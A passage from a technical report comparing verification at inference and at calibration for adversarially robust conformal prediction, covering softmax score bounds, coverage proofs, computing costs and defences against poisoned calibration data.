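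### Passing the bounds through softmax

A verifier can capture such conflicts by treating softmax as one more layer and bounding the probability itself. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately works poorly. In the two-ReLU example, it gives an upper bound of exp(3)/2, or about 10, on the probability. The documentation for LeanCert's *Verified Softmax and LogSumExp* describes the same problem, which LeanCert fixes by writing softmax in terms of logit differences. This keeps the result between 0 and 1.

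A CROWN-style verifier needs linear bounds on softmax, as it does on a ReLU, but the softmax bounds can be very loose. Wei and colleagues drew random sets of probabilities, converted them to logits and let each logit move by up to 1 in either direction. For labels with low probability, the linear upper bound from earlier work was on average at least ten times further from the true probability than the corner bound was. This matters because a lower score bound requires an upper bound on the probability, and a robust set should exclude low-probability labels. The linear lower bound on the probability, however, was tighter on average than the corner bound.

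Wei and colleagues derived curved bounds that are tighter than the linear ones. Over the box alone, these bounds cannot improve on the value at the corner, because softmax attains that value there. They help when an optimiser also accounts for how the logits depend on the input and can rule out the corner.

One of their experiments comes close to computing upper score bounds. They bounded the worst negative log-likelihood, −log p_y for the true label y, by maximising −p_y, which is the score minus 1. For an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/256, the average bound over 100 images was 2.118 with linear softmax bounds and 2.014 with the better pair of curved ones, compared with a value of 1.538 without any perturbation. The time per image rose from 19.5 seconds with the linear bounds to 95.3 seconds with the curved ones, but they used a general-purpose solver, and a specialised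 one could probably be faster.

Tangent planes to the curved bounds are linear, so CROWN can use them directly. Wei and colleagues tested this on networks with softmax in their hidden layers. For a medium-sized classifier of handwritten digits at a budget of 5/256, the share of images they could certify rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. They attribute the gain to approximating softmax as a whole, whereas the older method approximates each step and accumulates errors.

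Jeary and colleagues define the score as 1 minus the "model-predicted likelihood" and use the verifier's bound on that likelihood. They do not specify whether the verified network included softmax or whether they bounded the logits and then evaluated softmax at a corner of those bounds. Their list of layers contains no softmax, which suggests they bounded the logits, but auto_LiRPA bounds the output of whatever model it is given, so either is possible. The choice affects only the size of their prediction sets. Bounding logit differences might have made the sets smaller.

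### A score that uses one logit

The defender can also change the score so that no corner arises. Massena and colleagues use

S(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b)/T),

where b is an offset and T is a positive scale called the temperature. This score depends only on y's own logit and decreases as that logit rises. Its lower bound over the ball is therefore the score at U_y, and its upper bound is the score at L_y. If the logit bounds are exact, so are the score bounds, however many labels there are.

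With these bounds, b and T do not affect the prediction sets. The method amounts to a cut-off on raw logits, since the threshold q corresponds to some logit value c and a label y enters the robust set exactly when U_y is at least c.

A raw logit carries less information than a softmax probability. A logit of 3 gives the same sigmoid score whether the only other class has a logit of 0 or 5, but the softmax probability is 0.95 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. On clean CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet50 and a 90% target, Massena and colleagues found that ordinary conformal sets averaged 1.088 labels with the softmax score and 1.144 with the sigmoid score.

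The order reversed when they computed robust sets. They used CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 and a 1-Lipschitz network, in which no logit can change by more than the distance the input moves. The sets averaged 2.38 labels with softmax, at 95.6% coverage, and 1.72 with the sigmoid, at 94.9%. The corner bound explains at least part of this. It allows y's logit to rise by 0.03 while every other logit falls by 0.03, so the differences that determine the softmax score each shift by 0.06. The sigmoid score depends only on y's logit, which can shift by at most 0.03.

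This is good evidence for the sigmoid score over softmax with a corner bound, but weaker evidence against softmax in general. Two logits that respond to the same features cannot move 0.03 in opposite directions, so bounding their difference directly could close some of the gap. The clean and robust comparisons also use different networks. Massena and colleagues trained theirs with a loss designed for Lipschitz networks, which may make individual logits more informative than they are in a ResNet50.

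The advantage could disappear in an ordinary network whose logits rise and fall together. In the example with logits 3h and 2h, the first logit ranges over 6 units, but the difference between them ranges over only 2. A sigmoid score would have to allow for all 6 units, while a softmax score with a bound on the difference would have to allow for only 2.

### Scores that add up ranked probabilities

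Adaptive scores aim to give larger sets on hard inputs. They rank the labels from most to least probable and add up the probabilities until they reach y:

A(x, y) = the sum of p_k(x) over all labels k with p_k(x) ≥ p_y(x).

An attacker can change both the probabilities and the ranking, so a verifier has to bound both. Label k ranks above y when f_k − f_y is positive, so the verifier must determine the sign of that difference over the whole perturbation ball. Separate bounds on the two logits determine the sign only when their ranges do not overlap.

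For a lower bound on A, let G contain y and every label that the verifier has proved to rank at or above y throughout the ball. The score always includes at least the labels in G. Their total probability rises with their own logits and falls with the others, so the corner argument applies to the group:

A(x′, y) ≥ Σ_{k∈G} exp(L_k) / (Σ_{k∈G} exp(L_k) + Σ_{j∉G} exp(U_j)).

For an upper bound on the score, the group must contain every label that the verifier cannot prove ranks below y. The group's logits are set to their upper bounds and all other logits to their lower bounds. Each label whose rank relative to y is uncertain therefore widens the gap between the score's upper and lower bounds.

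Some of this gap remains even with a complete verifier, because the adaptive score jumps when two labels swap ranks. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11. The second label's adaptive score is 0.89. If a tiny perturbation makes it the top-ranked label, its score drops to about 0.445, while 1 − p_y stays close to 0.56. The defender has to allow for the whole drop whenever such a swap is possible within the perturbation budget.

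## The case for verifying each test input

Verification at inference (VRCP-I), which Jeary and colleagues introduced, leaves calibration unchanged and runs the verifier on each input the system receives. Its main strength is that coverage carries over from each clean input to its attacked version, not only on average.

### The procedure

The defender computes the ordinary threshold q from clean calibration data. For a received input x̃, which may or may not be under attack, there are two steps:

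1. For every label y, run the verifier on the ball B_ε(x̃) to get an upper bound p_up on the label's probability, and set s_low(x̃, y) = 1 − p_up.
2. Return the set C_ε(x̃) = {y : s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q}.

VRCP-I drops a label only if the verifier proves that the label's score stays above q throughout the ball. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, an attacker removed the true label from the ordinary prediction set by lowering its probability from 0.6 to 0.19. VRCP-I keeps the label because the clean input lies in the ball around the attacked one. Any sound upper bound on the label's probability over that ball is therefore at least 0.6, so the lower bound on its score is at most 0.4, which is below the threshold.

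### The proof

As before, x is the clean test input, y its true answer and x̃ the attacked input, within ε of x.

1. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies in B_ε(x̃).
2. The verifier is sound, so s_low(x̃, y) ≤ S(x′, y) for every x′ in B_ε(x̃).
3. Choosing x′ = x gives s_low(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y).
4. If S(x, y) ≤ q, then s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q, so y stays in the set.
5. Therefore P[y ∈ C_ε(x̃)] ≥ P[S(x, y) ≤ q] ≥ 1−α.

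The argument uses probability only in its last step, where it applies the ordinary conformal guarantee to the clean input, so the attacked input does not have to be exchangeable with the calibration data. The verifier also adds no chance of error, whereas methods that estimate their bounds from random samples have to set aside part of α to cover the chance that an estimate is wrong.

The implication in step 4 holds for each example separately, so it gives a stronger guarantee than marginal coverage. If the ordinary sets contain the right label for 95% of clean cat photographs, the VRCP-I sets contain it for at least 95% of those photographs after an attack. The same is true for any other group and any particular calibration set. A group that the ordinary sets cover badly may still be covered badly, but an attacker cannot reduce its coverage below the clean level.

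With verification at calibration (VRCP-C), an attacker can sometimes remove the true label even when its clean score is below q, the threshold from clean calibration. Suppose the clean score is 0.5, the attacker can raise it to 0.99, and q is 0.8. If VRCP-C raises the threshold to 0.95, the attacker can still remove the label. VRCP-I keeps it because its lower bound on the score is at most 0.5, which is below q.

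### What the attacker may know

Nothing in the proof depends on how the attacker chose x̃, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the threshold, the calibration data and the verifier as well as the network. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, the guarantee has every perturbation inside the probability:

P[y ∈ C_ε(x̃) for every x̃ in B_ε(x)] ≥ 1−α.

Jeary and colleagues write "for every perturbation" outside the probability. Read literally, this is a weaker guarantee, because it only covers applying the same perturbation to all inputs. Suppose there are ten possible perturbations, and each makes the sets fail on a different tenth of the images. Coverage is 90% under any one perturbation, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image reduces it to zero. Their proof rules this out by showing that a true label in the clean set stays in the set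 under every perturbation.

Some randomized methods have to hide their noise from the attacker. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* adds random noise to each input, and its guarantee under attack is an average over that noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break coverage. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, likewise assume an attacker who knows the model but not the noise, which the defender draws afresh for each query. VRCP-I adds no noise, so it doesn't need this secrecy.

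However, the guarantee covers only one kind of attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) note that an attacker may instead want to enlarge the sets or target only some labels. Step 4 protects the targeted labels but does not itself limit set size. If the bounds are exact, the attacked set can contain only labels that the clean input would get with twice the budget, because everything within ε of x̃ is within 2ε of x. If the verifier's bounds are loose, the set can contain additional labels.

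### When perturbations are not symmetric

Step 1 of the proof fails when the attacker can make a change but not its reverse. The defender then has to search the inverse ball, which contains every input the attacker could have started from:

B⁻¹(x̃) = {x′ : x̃ ∈ B(x′)}.

For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, the set of clean inputs the defender must consider is the ordinary ball around the test input. For binary data, if the attacker may change up to three 0s to 1s and up to one 1 to a 0, the defender must allow for the reverse changes, which are up to three from 1 to 0 and up to one from 0 to 1.

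The difference matters for text. Suppose an attacker who may insert one word changes the spam message "claim your prize now" to "claim your prize now regards". A defender who searches over further insertions checks only messages of five or six words and never reaches the original. Searching over deletions does reach it and involves only five possible deletions, compared with 180,000 possible insertions for a vocabulary of 30,000 words. If the attacker deletes words instead, the defender has to search over the much larger set of insertions.

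Even deletions soon become too numerous to list. There are about 17 trillion ways to delete ten words from a 100-word text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence that lists deletions to protect a filter for harmful language-model prompts. It deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a prompt and flags the prompt if the filter flags any resulting version. If the filter would have flagged the original prompt, erase-and-check still flags it after the attacker's insertions. But for k inserted blocks of up to d tokens each in a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows like (nd)^k. With n = 100 and d = 20, that is on the order of 2,000 versions for one block and 4 million for two.

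A verifier can bound all the deletions together. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. To try to prove that the network does not become more confident as its input loses words, they computed an upper bound on a label's probability over all possible deletions. VRCP-I needs the same kind of bound against an attacker who inserts words. A bound over all deletions is still valid if the attacker can insert only a few words, but it is looser than necessary.

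Most verifiers cannot do this directly. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that interval propagation assumes an input of fixed length, but insertions and deletions change the length. Welbl and colleagues avoided this problem because their network sums its results over the words, so its last layers receive a vector of the same length however many words are deleted. They calculated the effect of deletions on that vector and used interval propagation for the last layers.

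Abad Rocamora and colleagues use Lipschitz constants instead, and measure distance by the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements. This distance is symmetric, so the inverse ball is the same as the ordinary ball. On a collection of news articles, they certified correct predictions for 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two.

### Which labels the set contains

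Suppose a label y is in the ordinary set at some point x′ of the ball around the received input. Then s_low(x̃, y) ≤ S(x′, y) ≤ q, so y is also in the VRCP-I set. The VRCP-I set therefore contains the union of the ordinary sets over the whole ball:

C_ε(x̃) ⊇ ⋃ C(x′), taken over all x′ in B_ε(x̃).

Jeary and colleagues prove this and conclude that the VRCP-I set always contains the ordinary set at the received input x̃, since x̃ is in the ball. Switching from ordinary conformal prediction to VRCP-I can therefore add labels but never remove them, whether or not the input was attacked.

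If the bounds are exact and the score is continuous, the VRCP-I set equals the union of the ordinary sets for all points in the ball. Any of these points could be the clean input, so a defender who wants to keep every label in the clean input's ordinary set can't use a smaller set. Better verifiers can shrink the VRCP-I set to this union but no further.

Robust coverage alone allows a method to drop some labels that the clean set contained, as long as the true label is still included often enough. VRCP-I never drops these labels, so its coverage is usually above the target. Step 3 of the proof compares the true label's clean score with the lowest score in the ball, which rarely occurs at the clean input. The robust set therefore includes some true labels that the ordinary set misses on clean inputs, along with many wrong ones.

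### Sets that follow the input and the budget

The number of labels that VRCP-I adds depends on how much the network's output can change near the received input. The two-label network from the previous section, with logits ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gives each label probability 0.5 at (1, 0) and (−2, 0). With q = 0.3, a label needs a probability of at least 0.7, so the ordinary set is empty at both points.

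With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, each label's score can fall to 0.119 around (1, 0), so VRCP-I includes both labels. Around (−2, 0), both ReLUs are inactive throughout the ball, so the probabilities stay at 0.5. Interval propagation is enough to prove this, so the set stays empty.

A bound based on a single Lipschitz constant would treat the two points alike. The difference between the logits changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and this limit alone would also put both labels in the set at (−2, 0). Massena and colleagues point out that a global bound of this kind shifts every score by the same amount, so it makes no difference whether the defender corrects the test scores or the calibration scores. The choice matters for verifiers because their bounds are local.

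Calibration in VRCP-I does not involve the budget ε, so the defender can change the budget or the norm from one input to the next and keep the same threshold. Jeary and colleagues recommend VRCP-I when the budget varies, since VRCP-C would need a new calibration for each budget. A system might use a small budget for images from its own cameras and a larger one for pictures that strangers upload. An organisation that already uses conformal prediction can keep its existing threshold if the score function stays the same.

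The defender can also compute sets for several budgets without weakening the guarantee. If the ordinary set at the clean input contains the true label, so does every VRCP-I set whose budget is at least as large as the actual perturbation. Therefore, with probability at least 1−α, all of these sets contain the true label.

The attacker must not be able to exploit the rule for choosing ε. If the system assigned a small ε to images that look clean, an attacker could make a large change that leaves the image looking clean, and the original would then lie outside the ball. A rule based on the image's source avoids this if the attacker cannot fake the source.

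### What it costs

VRCP-I runs the verifier on every test input, which delays each answer. It needs a score bound for every candidate label, because the defender does not know which one is true. VRCP-C needs a bound only for the true label of each calibration example. Jeary and colleagues used 4,500 calibration images and tested on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 200 bounds per test image, VRCP-I needs more bounds for 23 test images than VRCP-C needs for the whole calibration set. The difference in computing time is smaller than the difference in the number of bounds, because a verifier can bound many labels in one batch.

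The defender can avoid some of this work. They know q in advance and only need to check whether each label's lower bound is above it. A label needs no verification if it is in the ordinary set at x̃ or if PGD finds a point in the ball where its score is at most q, because VRCP-I always includes such labels. For the remaining labels, the defender can try a fast method such as CROWN first and use a slower one only where CROWN fails to exclude the label. If time runs out, the label stays in the set, which can make the set larger but doesn't reduce coverage. Jeary and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that bounds every label's score.

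The verifier also needs the network's architecture and weights, because it computes its bounds layer by layer. VRCP-I requires the weights, the verifier and enough computing power wherever the system answers queries, so a defender who can reach a model only through an online service that returns probabilities cannot use it. VRCP-C needs the weights only during calibration, and whoever runs the system afterwards needs just the threshold and the model's outputs. The verified network must be the one that produced the calibration scores. If the defender calibrates with a compressed copy but verifies the original, the lower bound may exceed the clean score, and the proof no longer holds.

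## The case for verifying the calibration data

Verification at calibration (VRCP-C) runs the verifier before the system receives any queries and uses the results only to set a higher threshold. Jeary and colleagues introduced the method alongside VRCP-I, and Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) proposed a calibration-time variant for bounds based on random noise.

### The procedure

The calibration inputs are clean, and the defender knows their true labels.

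1. For each calibration example (x_i, y_i), run the verifier on the ball B_ε(x_i) to get a lower bound p_low on the true label's probability, and set s_high(x_i, y_i) = 1 − p_low.
2. Sort the n upper bounds and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q_high.
3. For a received input x̃, return C_ε(x̃) = {y : S(x̃, y) ≤ q_high}.

Each upper bound is at least as high as the clean score, so q_high is at least as high as the ordinary threshold q, and the VRCP-C set contains the ordinary set at every input. VRCP-C amounts to ordinary conformal prediction with a smaller error rate than the user asked for, and the verifier's bounds determine how much smaller.

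The ball contains everything the attacker could turn a clean input into, so VRCP-C does not need the inverse ball. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* includes the difference between the two balls in its theorem. For text, verification is therefore easier with VRCP-C when the attacker deletes words and with VRCP-I when the attacker inserts them.

### The proof

Let x be the clean test input, y its true answer and x̃ the attacked input. Let t_i be the exact maximum of S(x′, y_i) over the ball around x_i, and t the same maximum for the test example. Let q* be the kth smallest of t₁, …, tₙ.

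1. The same function produces all n+1 maxima, so they are exchangeable, and the ordinary rank argument gives P[t ≤ q*] ≥ 1−α.
2. The verifier is sound, so s_high(x_i, y_i) ≥ t_i for every i. Raising numbers in a list cannot lower the kth smallest, so q_high ≥ q*.
3. The attacked input lies in B_ε(x), so S(x̃, y) ≤ t.
4. If t ≤ q*, then S(x̃, y) ≤ t ≤ q* ≤ q_high, and y is in the set. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α.

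Step 3 holds for every point in the ball at once, so it holds even if the attacker knows the threshold and chooses a different perturbation for each input. The defender never computes t, which depends on the unknown clean input and its label.

A shorter proof, used by Zargarbashi and colleagues, treats s_high as the score and applies the rank argument to the upper bounds. That requires the defender to compute every bound the same way. The longer proof, which follows Jeary and colleagues, requires only that the bounds be sound, so the defender can run the verifier for a second on one example and an hour on another, or give up on an example and use the trivial bound of 1.

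This freedom can save a lot of computing. Tightening a bound already below the threshold does not change the kth smallest bound, so the defender can run a fast verifier on every example and a slow one only on examples whose bounds are at or above the threshold. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 451, so the slow verifier starts with 50 examples. If their bounds fall, the threshold falls too, and some of the other bounds become worth tightening.

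Looser bounds can only raise the threshold, which adds labels but never breaks the guarantee. The effect can be abrupt, though. Rank 451 leaves 49 examples above the threshold. If the verifier proves nothing about those 49, the sets don't change, but if it proves nothing about any 50, the threshold is 1 and every set contains every label. VRCP-I degrades more gradually, because a useless bound at one test input adds every label only to that input's set.

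### What coverage above the target reveals

Suppose now that the defender uses one fixed verifier, with the same settings for every example, and that no two bounds are equal. The upper bound of a fresh clean example is then equally likely to take any rank among the n+1, so

P[s_high(X, Y) ≤ q_high] = k/(n+1),

which lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1). Any example that meets this condition stays covered under every attack within the budget. Coverage under a particular attack is therefore

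k/(n+1) + P[S(X̃, Y) ≤ q_high < s_high(X, Y)].

The second term counts examples that the verifier could not protect and the attack did not break. On those examples, the attack missed the worst point, the verifier's bound was above the true worst score, or both. Coverage above the target thus measures the gap between the attack's score and the verifier's bound, but only on examples where the threshold lies between the two.

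Jeary and colleagues' experiments used 4,500 calibration images and a 90% target, so k/(n+1) is 4,051/4,501, or 90.002%. About 10% of test images should therefore have an upper bound above the threshold. The last column gives the share of those images on which PGD removed the true label.

| Data set and budget | VRCP-C coverage under PGD | Excess, in percentage points | Unprotected images that PGD broke |
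|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.03 | 99.5% | 9.5 | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 0.02 | 98.3% | 8.3 | 17% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ2, 0.02 | 96.5% | 6.5 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.001 | 93.1% | 3.1 | 69% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, long-run coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution, whose standard deviation here is about 0.45 percentage points. Jeary and colleagues also averaged over 50 random splits.

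The figures do not show how much of the gap is due to the attack and how much to the verifier. In the three ℓ2 experiments, PGD reduced the coverage of the ordinary sets only to 87.8–89.0%, so it moved few true labels across the ordinary threshold. Either these networks are fairly stable at such small budgets and the bounds are loose, or PGD failed to find much more damaging perturbations.

A defender can get a lower limit on q* by also attacking the calibration examples and taking the kth smallest of the attacked scores. The upper limit is q_high. If the two are close, a better verifier would hardly shrink the prediction sets. Using the lower limit as the threshold would be calibration on simulated attacks, which *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies. Coverage would then depend on how the simulated attack compares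 with the real one.

The same reasoning applies as the budget grows. In Jeary and colleagues' three regression tasks, VRCP-C coverage under attack was between 90.5% and 91.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and between 92.4% and 97.7% at 0.04. The verifier guarantees the same coverage at both budgets, so the rise comes from a wider gap between the attack and the bound, as one would expect from bounds that loosen with the budget.

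If the bounds are exact and the attacker always finds the worst point, the second term is zero and VRCP-C has no excess coverage. With a large calibration set, no lower threshold on the plain score could guarantee robust coverage. VRCP-I can exceed its target even then, because it may keep true labels that the ordinary set misses.

A defender who keeps the ordinary threshold q can also use upper bounds on the scores to guarantee a level of coverage for the ordinary sets under attack, by computing the share of bounds that lie below q on a labelled set separate from the calibration data. Massena and colleagues use the separate set to correct a mistake they found in two earlier guarantees, one by Gendler and colleagues and the other in the second half of the proposition that introduces Zargarbashi and colleagues' calibration-time variant. Both guarantees count the bounds on the calibration examples.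 The rank argument needs a rank fixed in advance, but here the rank depends on q, which comes from the same examples. The mistake does not affect VRCP-C, whose rank depends only on n and α.

### A worked comparison

A small example shows how the two methods can return different sets. With nine calibration examples and α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8.

| Calibration example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
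|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Upper bound | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The ordinary threshold is q = 0.50, and the VRCP-C threshold is q_high = 0.72. At the received test input, labels A, B and C have scores of 0.20, 0.65 and 0.90. These scores are sigmoid-based and use one logit each, so the corresponding probabilities need not add up to 1. The ordinary set is {A}, and VRCP-C returns {A, B}.

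The VRCP-I set depends on the verifier's lower bound for each label's score over inputs near the received one. If the bounds for the three labels are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.87, only A's is at or below 0.50, so the set is {A}. If they are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.48, the set contains all three labels. VRCP-C returns {A, B} in both cases because it uses only the scores at the received input.

A label whose score is above q enters the VRCP-I set if that score could drop to q or below. It enters the VRCP-C set if its score is at most q_high, which is 0.22 above q for every label and every input.

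| Label | Distance above q | VRCP-C allowance | Drop at a stable input | Drop at an unstable input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Already below | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

VRCP-C allows for more movement in B's score than necessary at the stable input, and too little in C's score at the unstable one. If C is the true label at the unstable input and its clean score was 0.48, the attacker has removed it from the VRCP-C set, but VRCP-I would have kept it. Robust coverage still holds because the error rate α already allows for such misses on average.

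The allowance always lies between the smallest and largest gap between a clean score and its upper bound, here 0.03 and 0.22. The examples near the threshold determine its exact value of 0.22, which is not an average over the calibration examples. If the upper bound of the first example were 0.60 instead of 0.08, the eighth smallest bound would still be 0.72. Instability on easy examples therefore does not raise VRCP-C's threshold as long as their worst scores stay below it.

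VRCP-C also uses the verifier only to compute lower bounds on the probabilities of true labels. It therefore avoids the loose upper bounds that Wei and colleagues found for unlikely labels when a verifier passes linear bounds through softmax.

Zargarbashi and colleagues saw a similar effect with their noise-based bounds, which have to allow for sampling error. Their method gave smaller sets when it bounded the calibration scores instead of the test scores. They explain that the allowance for sampling error loosens the bounds most for unlikely labels, whose scores cluster at one end of the range, and that only the test-time version has to bound these labels' scores. This advantage of verifying the calibration data does not always lead to smaller sets. In Jeary and colleagues' classification experiments, the VRCP-I sets were somewhat smaller.

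### When the two methods return the same sets

VRCP-C and VRCP-I give the same prediction sets if every score can move by the same amount c, for every input and label. The bounds are s_low(x, y) = S(x, y) − c and s_high(x, y) = S(x, y) + c. Adding c to all n calibration scores adds c to the kth smallest, so q_high = q + c. VRCP-C includes y when S(x̃, y) ≤ q + c, and VRCP-I includes it when S(x̃, y) − c ≤ q, which is the same condition. This is why, as Massena and colleagues point out, the choice between the two makes no difference with a single global Lipschitz bound.

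*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* proves a more general version, in which the shift need not be constant, for the noise-based bounds it uses. In the notation here, suppose the upper bound depends only on the score, so that s_high = u(S) for some increasing function u, and the lower bound is s_low = d(S), where d is the inverse of u. An increasing function preserves ranks, so q_high = u(q). The condition S(x̃, y) ≤ u(q) is then equivalent to d(S(x̃, y)) ≤ q, so the sets are identical. The defender also needs only one bound, u(q), instead of one for each calibration example or test label.

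For example, if every logit can move by at most 0.03, the sigmoid score moves more in the middle of its range than near 0 or 1. The two methods still agree, because the new score depends only on the old one.

A verifier's bounds do not meet this condition. In the worked comparison, label B scores 0.65 in both cases, but its lower bound is 0.60 in one and 0.40 in the other, so no function of the score alone can give both bounds. The more the network's stability varies among inputs with similar scores, the more the VRCP-C and VRCP-I sets can differ.

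### When the cost falls, and what a new budget requires

VRCP-C computes n bounds in total, all before the first query. VRCP-I computes K bounds per query, one for each label, so it has computed more bounds than VRCP-C once it has answered more than n/K queries.

Zargarbashi and colleagues timed their noise-based bounds on CIFAR-10, with 204 calibration images and only 100 test images. Bounding the test scores took 3.08 seconds in total, and bounding the calibration scores took 0.94. The delay per query differed much more, at about 0.029 seconds per test image when bounding test scores and 0.0015 when bounding calibration scores. Both versions still had to average over random noise at test time. VRCP-C does not, so its delay per query is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction.

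When verification happens matters as much as how long it takes in total. Jeary and colleagues report that α-CROWN takes about 7.2 seconds per image on their CIFAR-100 network. At that rate, verifying 4,500 calibration images takes nine hours on one machine, but the defender can divide the images among several machines and finish before the system goes into use. VRCP-I would add several seconds to every answer.

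The defender can store the n upper bounds and change the error rate later by choosing a different rank, without running the verifier again. A new network, a larger budget or a different norm requires new bounds. The old VRCP-C threshold remains valid for a smaller budget in the same norm, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, but it is higher than necessary. A defender who expects to need several budgets can compute a threshold for each in advance.

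Switching between these thresholds from input to input can break the guarantee, because each threshold guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. Suppose 10% of images come from a trusted camera, the rest are uploads, and the target coverage is 90%. The threshold for the small budget might fail on every camera image and no uploads, while the threshold for the large budget fails on one in nine uploads and no camera images. Each threshold alone fails on 10% of all images, but a system that uses the small-budget threshold for camera images and the large-budget threshold for uploads fails on 20%.

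The defender can fix this by giving each calibration example the budget that the rule would assign to its source, then computing a single threshold from the resulting bounds. The rank argument then applies again, as long as the attacker cannot change an input's source. Alternatively, the defender can calibrate separately for each source, which also guarantees coverage for each source but leaves fewer examples per threshold.

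### Altered calibration data

Both methods assume that the calibration data are clean. An attacker who can alter those data would try to lower the true labels' scores, whereas one who alters test inputs would try to raise them. Lower calibration scores make the model look more reliable than it is, which lowers the threshold and makes the prediction sets too small on clean test inputs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter at most m calibration inputs, each within its own perturbation ball. The defender sees only the altered data and looks for the highest threshold that the original data could have produced. The true original set is one of the possible sets, so this worst-case threshold is at least q, and coverage at clean test inputs is still at least 1−α.

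Searching over all possible inputs is too hard, so the method replaces each ball with a range of scores between a proved lower bound and a proved upper bound. The argument requires only sound bounds. The method derives them from random noise, but a verifier could also compute them on the ball around each received calibration input, exactly as in VRCP-C.

They then find the threshold with an integer program, which takes a few minutes, but counting gives the same answer. The threshold can be as high as t if the defender can raise up to m scores to their upper bounds and leave at most k − 1 scores below t. The defender only has to find the highest such t, which is always one of the received scores or their upper bounds.

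Suppose the nine calibration examples in the worked comparison are the received data, and the attacker may have altered one of them. Raising the eighth score from 0.50 to 0.72 puts it above the ninth, so the threshold, which is the eighth smallest score, becomes 0.70. If the attacker may have altered two examples, raising the ninth score to 0.90 as well gives a threshold of 0.72. Allowing for more altered examples doesn't raise it further, because the threshold is also 0.72 when every score is at its upper bound. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that this limiting case has the same solution as their calibration-time defence against attacks on test inputs.

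If the attacker can alter only a few calibration examples, the defender can raise the threshold's rank instead of using a verifier. Suppose the original threshold is the kth lowest score and the attacker alters at most m examples. At least k of the k + m lowest received scores come from unaltered examples, so the (k + m)th received score is at least as high as the original threshold. With 500 examples, α = 0.1 and m = 3, the defender takes the 454th score instead of the 451st, however large the alterations were. This fails once m reaches 50, because the rank then exceeds 500. Verified bounds are therefore most useful against an attacker who can change many examples slightly.

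Zargarbashi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, prediction sets averaged 1.84 labels when the defender allowed for three altered images and 3.17 when it allowed for all of them being altered. With a budget of 0.25 and all images altered, the average was 7.32 of the ten labels. These figures depend on the noise-based bounds, and a verifier's bounds could give smaller or larger sets.

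The attacker might instead change the labels of calibration examples. The images stay the same, so the defender can compute the score of every possible label exactly, without bounds. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' test, which used small calibration sets, changing one label reduced ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two reduced it to 85.9%. The worst-case threshold restored coverage to about 90% in both cases, but increased the average set size from 1.41 to 1.58 for one changed label and 1.62 for two.

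If an attacker can alter both the calibration data and the test inputs, both defences are needed. Zargarbashi and colleagues combine the worst-case threshold with bounds at test time. In this report's notation, the prediction set includes y when s_low(x̃, y) is at most that threshold. Each correction adds labels to the set.

VRCP-C can also handle both attacks by doubling the radius of its calibration balls. A received calibration input is within ε of the clean input, which is within ε of any version a test-time attacker could produce, so a ball of radius 2ε around the received input contains all those versions. The upper bounds over these balls are therefore still at least the exact maxima t_i for the clean examples, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The system still needs no verifier at test time, but the bounds over the larger balls may be very loose.

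None of these bounds helps when the attacker adds or deletes examples, because an added example need not be close to any clean one. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, note that Zargarbashi and colleagues' threat model excludes this case. Their own method divides the calibration data into separate parts, computes a prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of the sets. Adding or deleting an example affects only one part, and therefore only one of the sets. They prove that an attacker limited to a certain number of changes cannot add or remove any label in a given prediction set, which is a different guarantee from average coverage.

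Accidental errors are much easier to handle than deliberate ones. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) considers data in which a fraction δ of examples comes from another distribution, and cites a 2023 result that replaces α with α(1−δ). Clean examples make up a fraction 1−δ of the mixture, so a miss rate of at most α(1−δ) on the mixture means at most α on clean examples. With α = 0.1 and 5% contamination, the defender calibrates at 0.095. This guarantee holds only if the contamination is random, because an attacker who sees the data can choose the examples with the most influence on the threshold.

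## Bounding scores without a verifier

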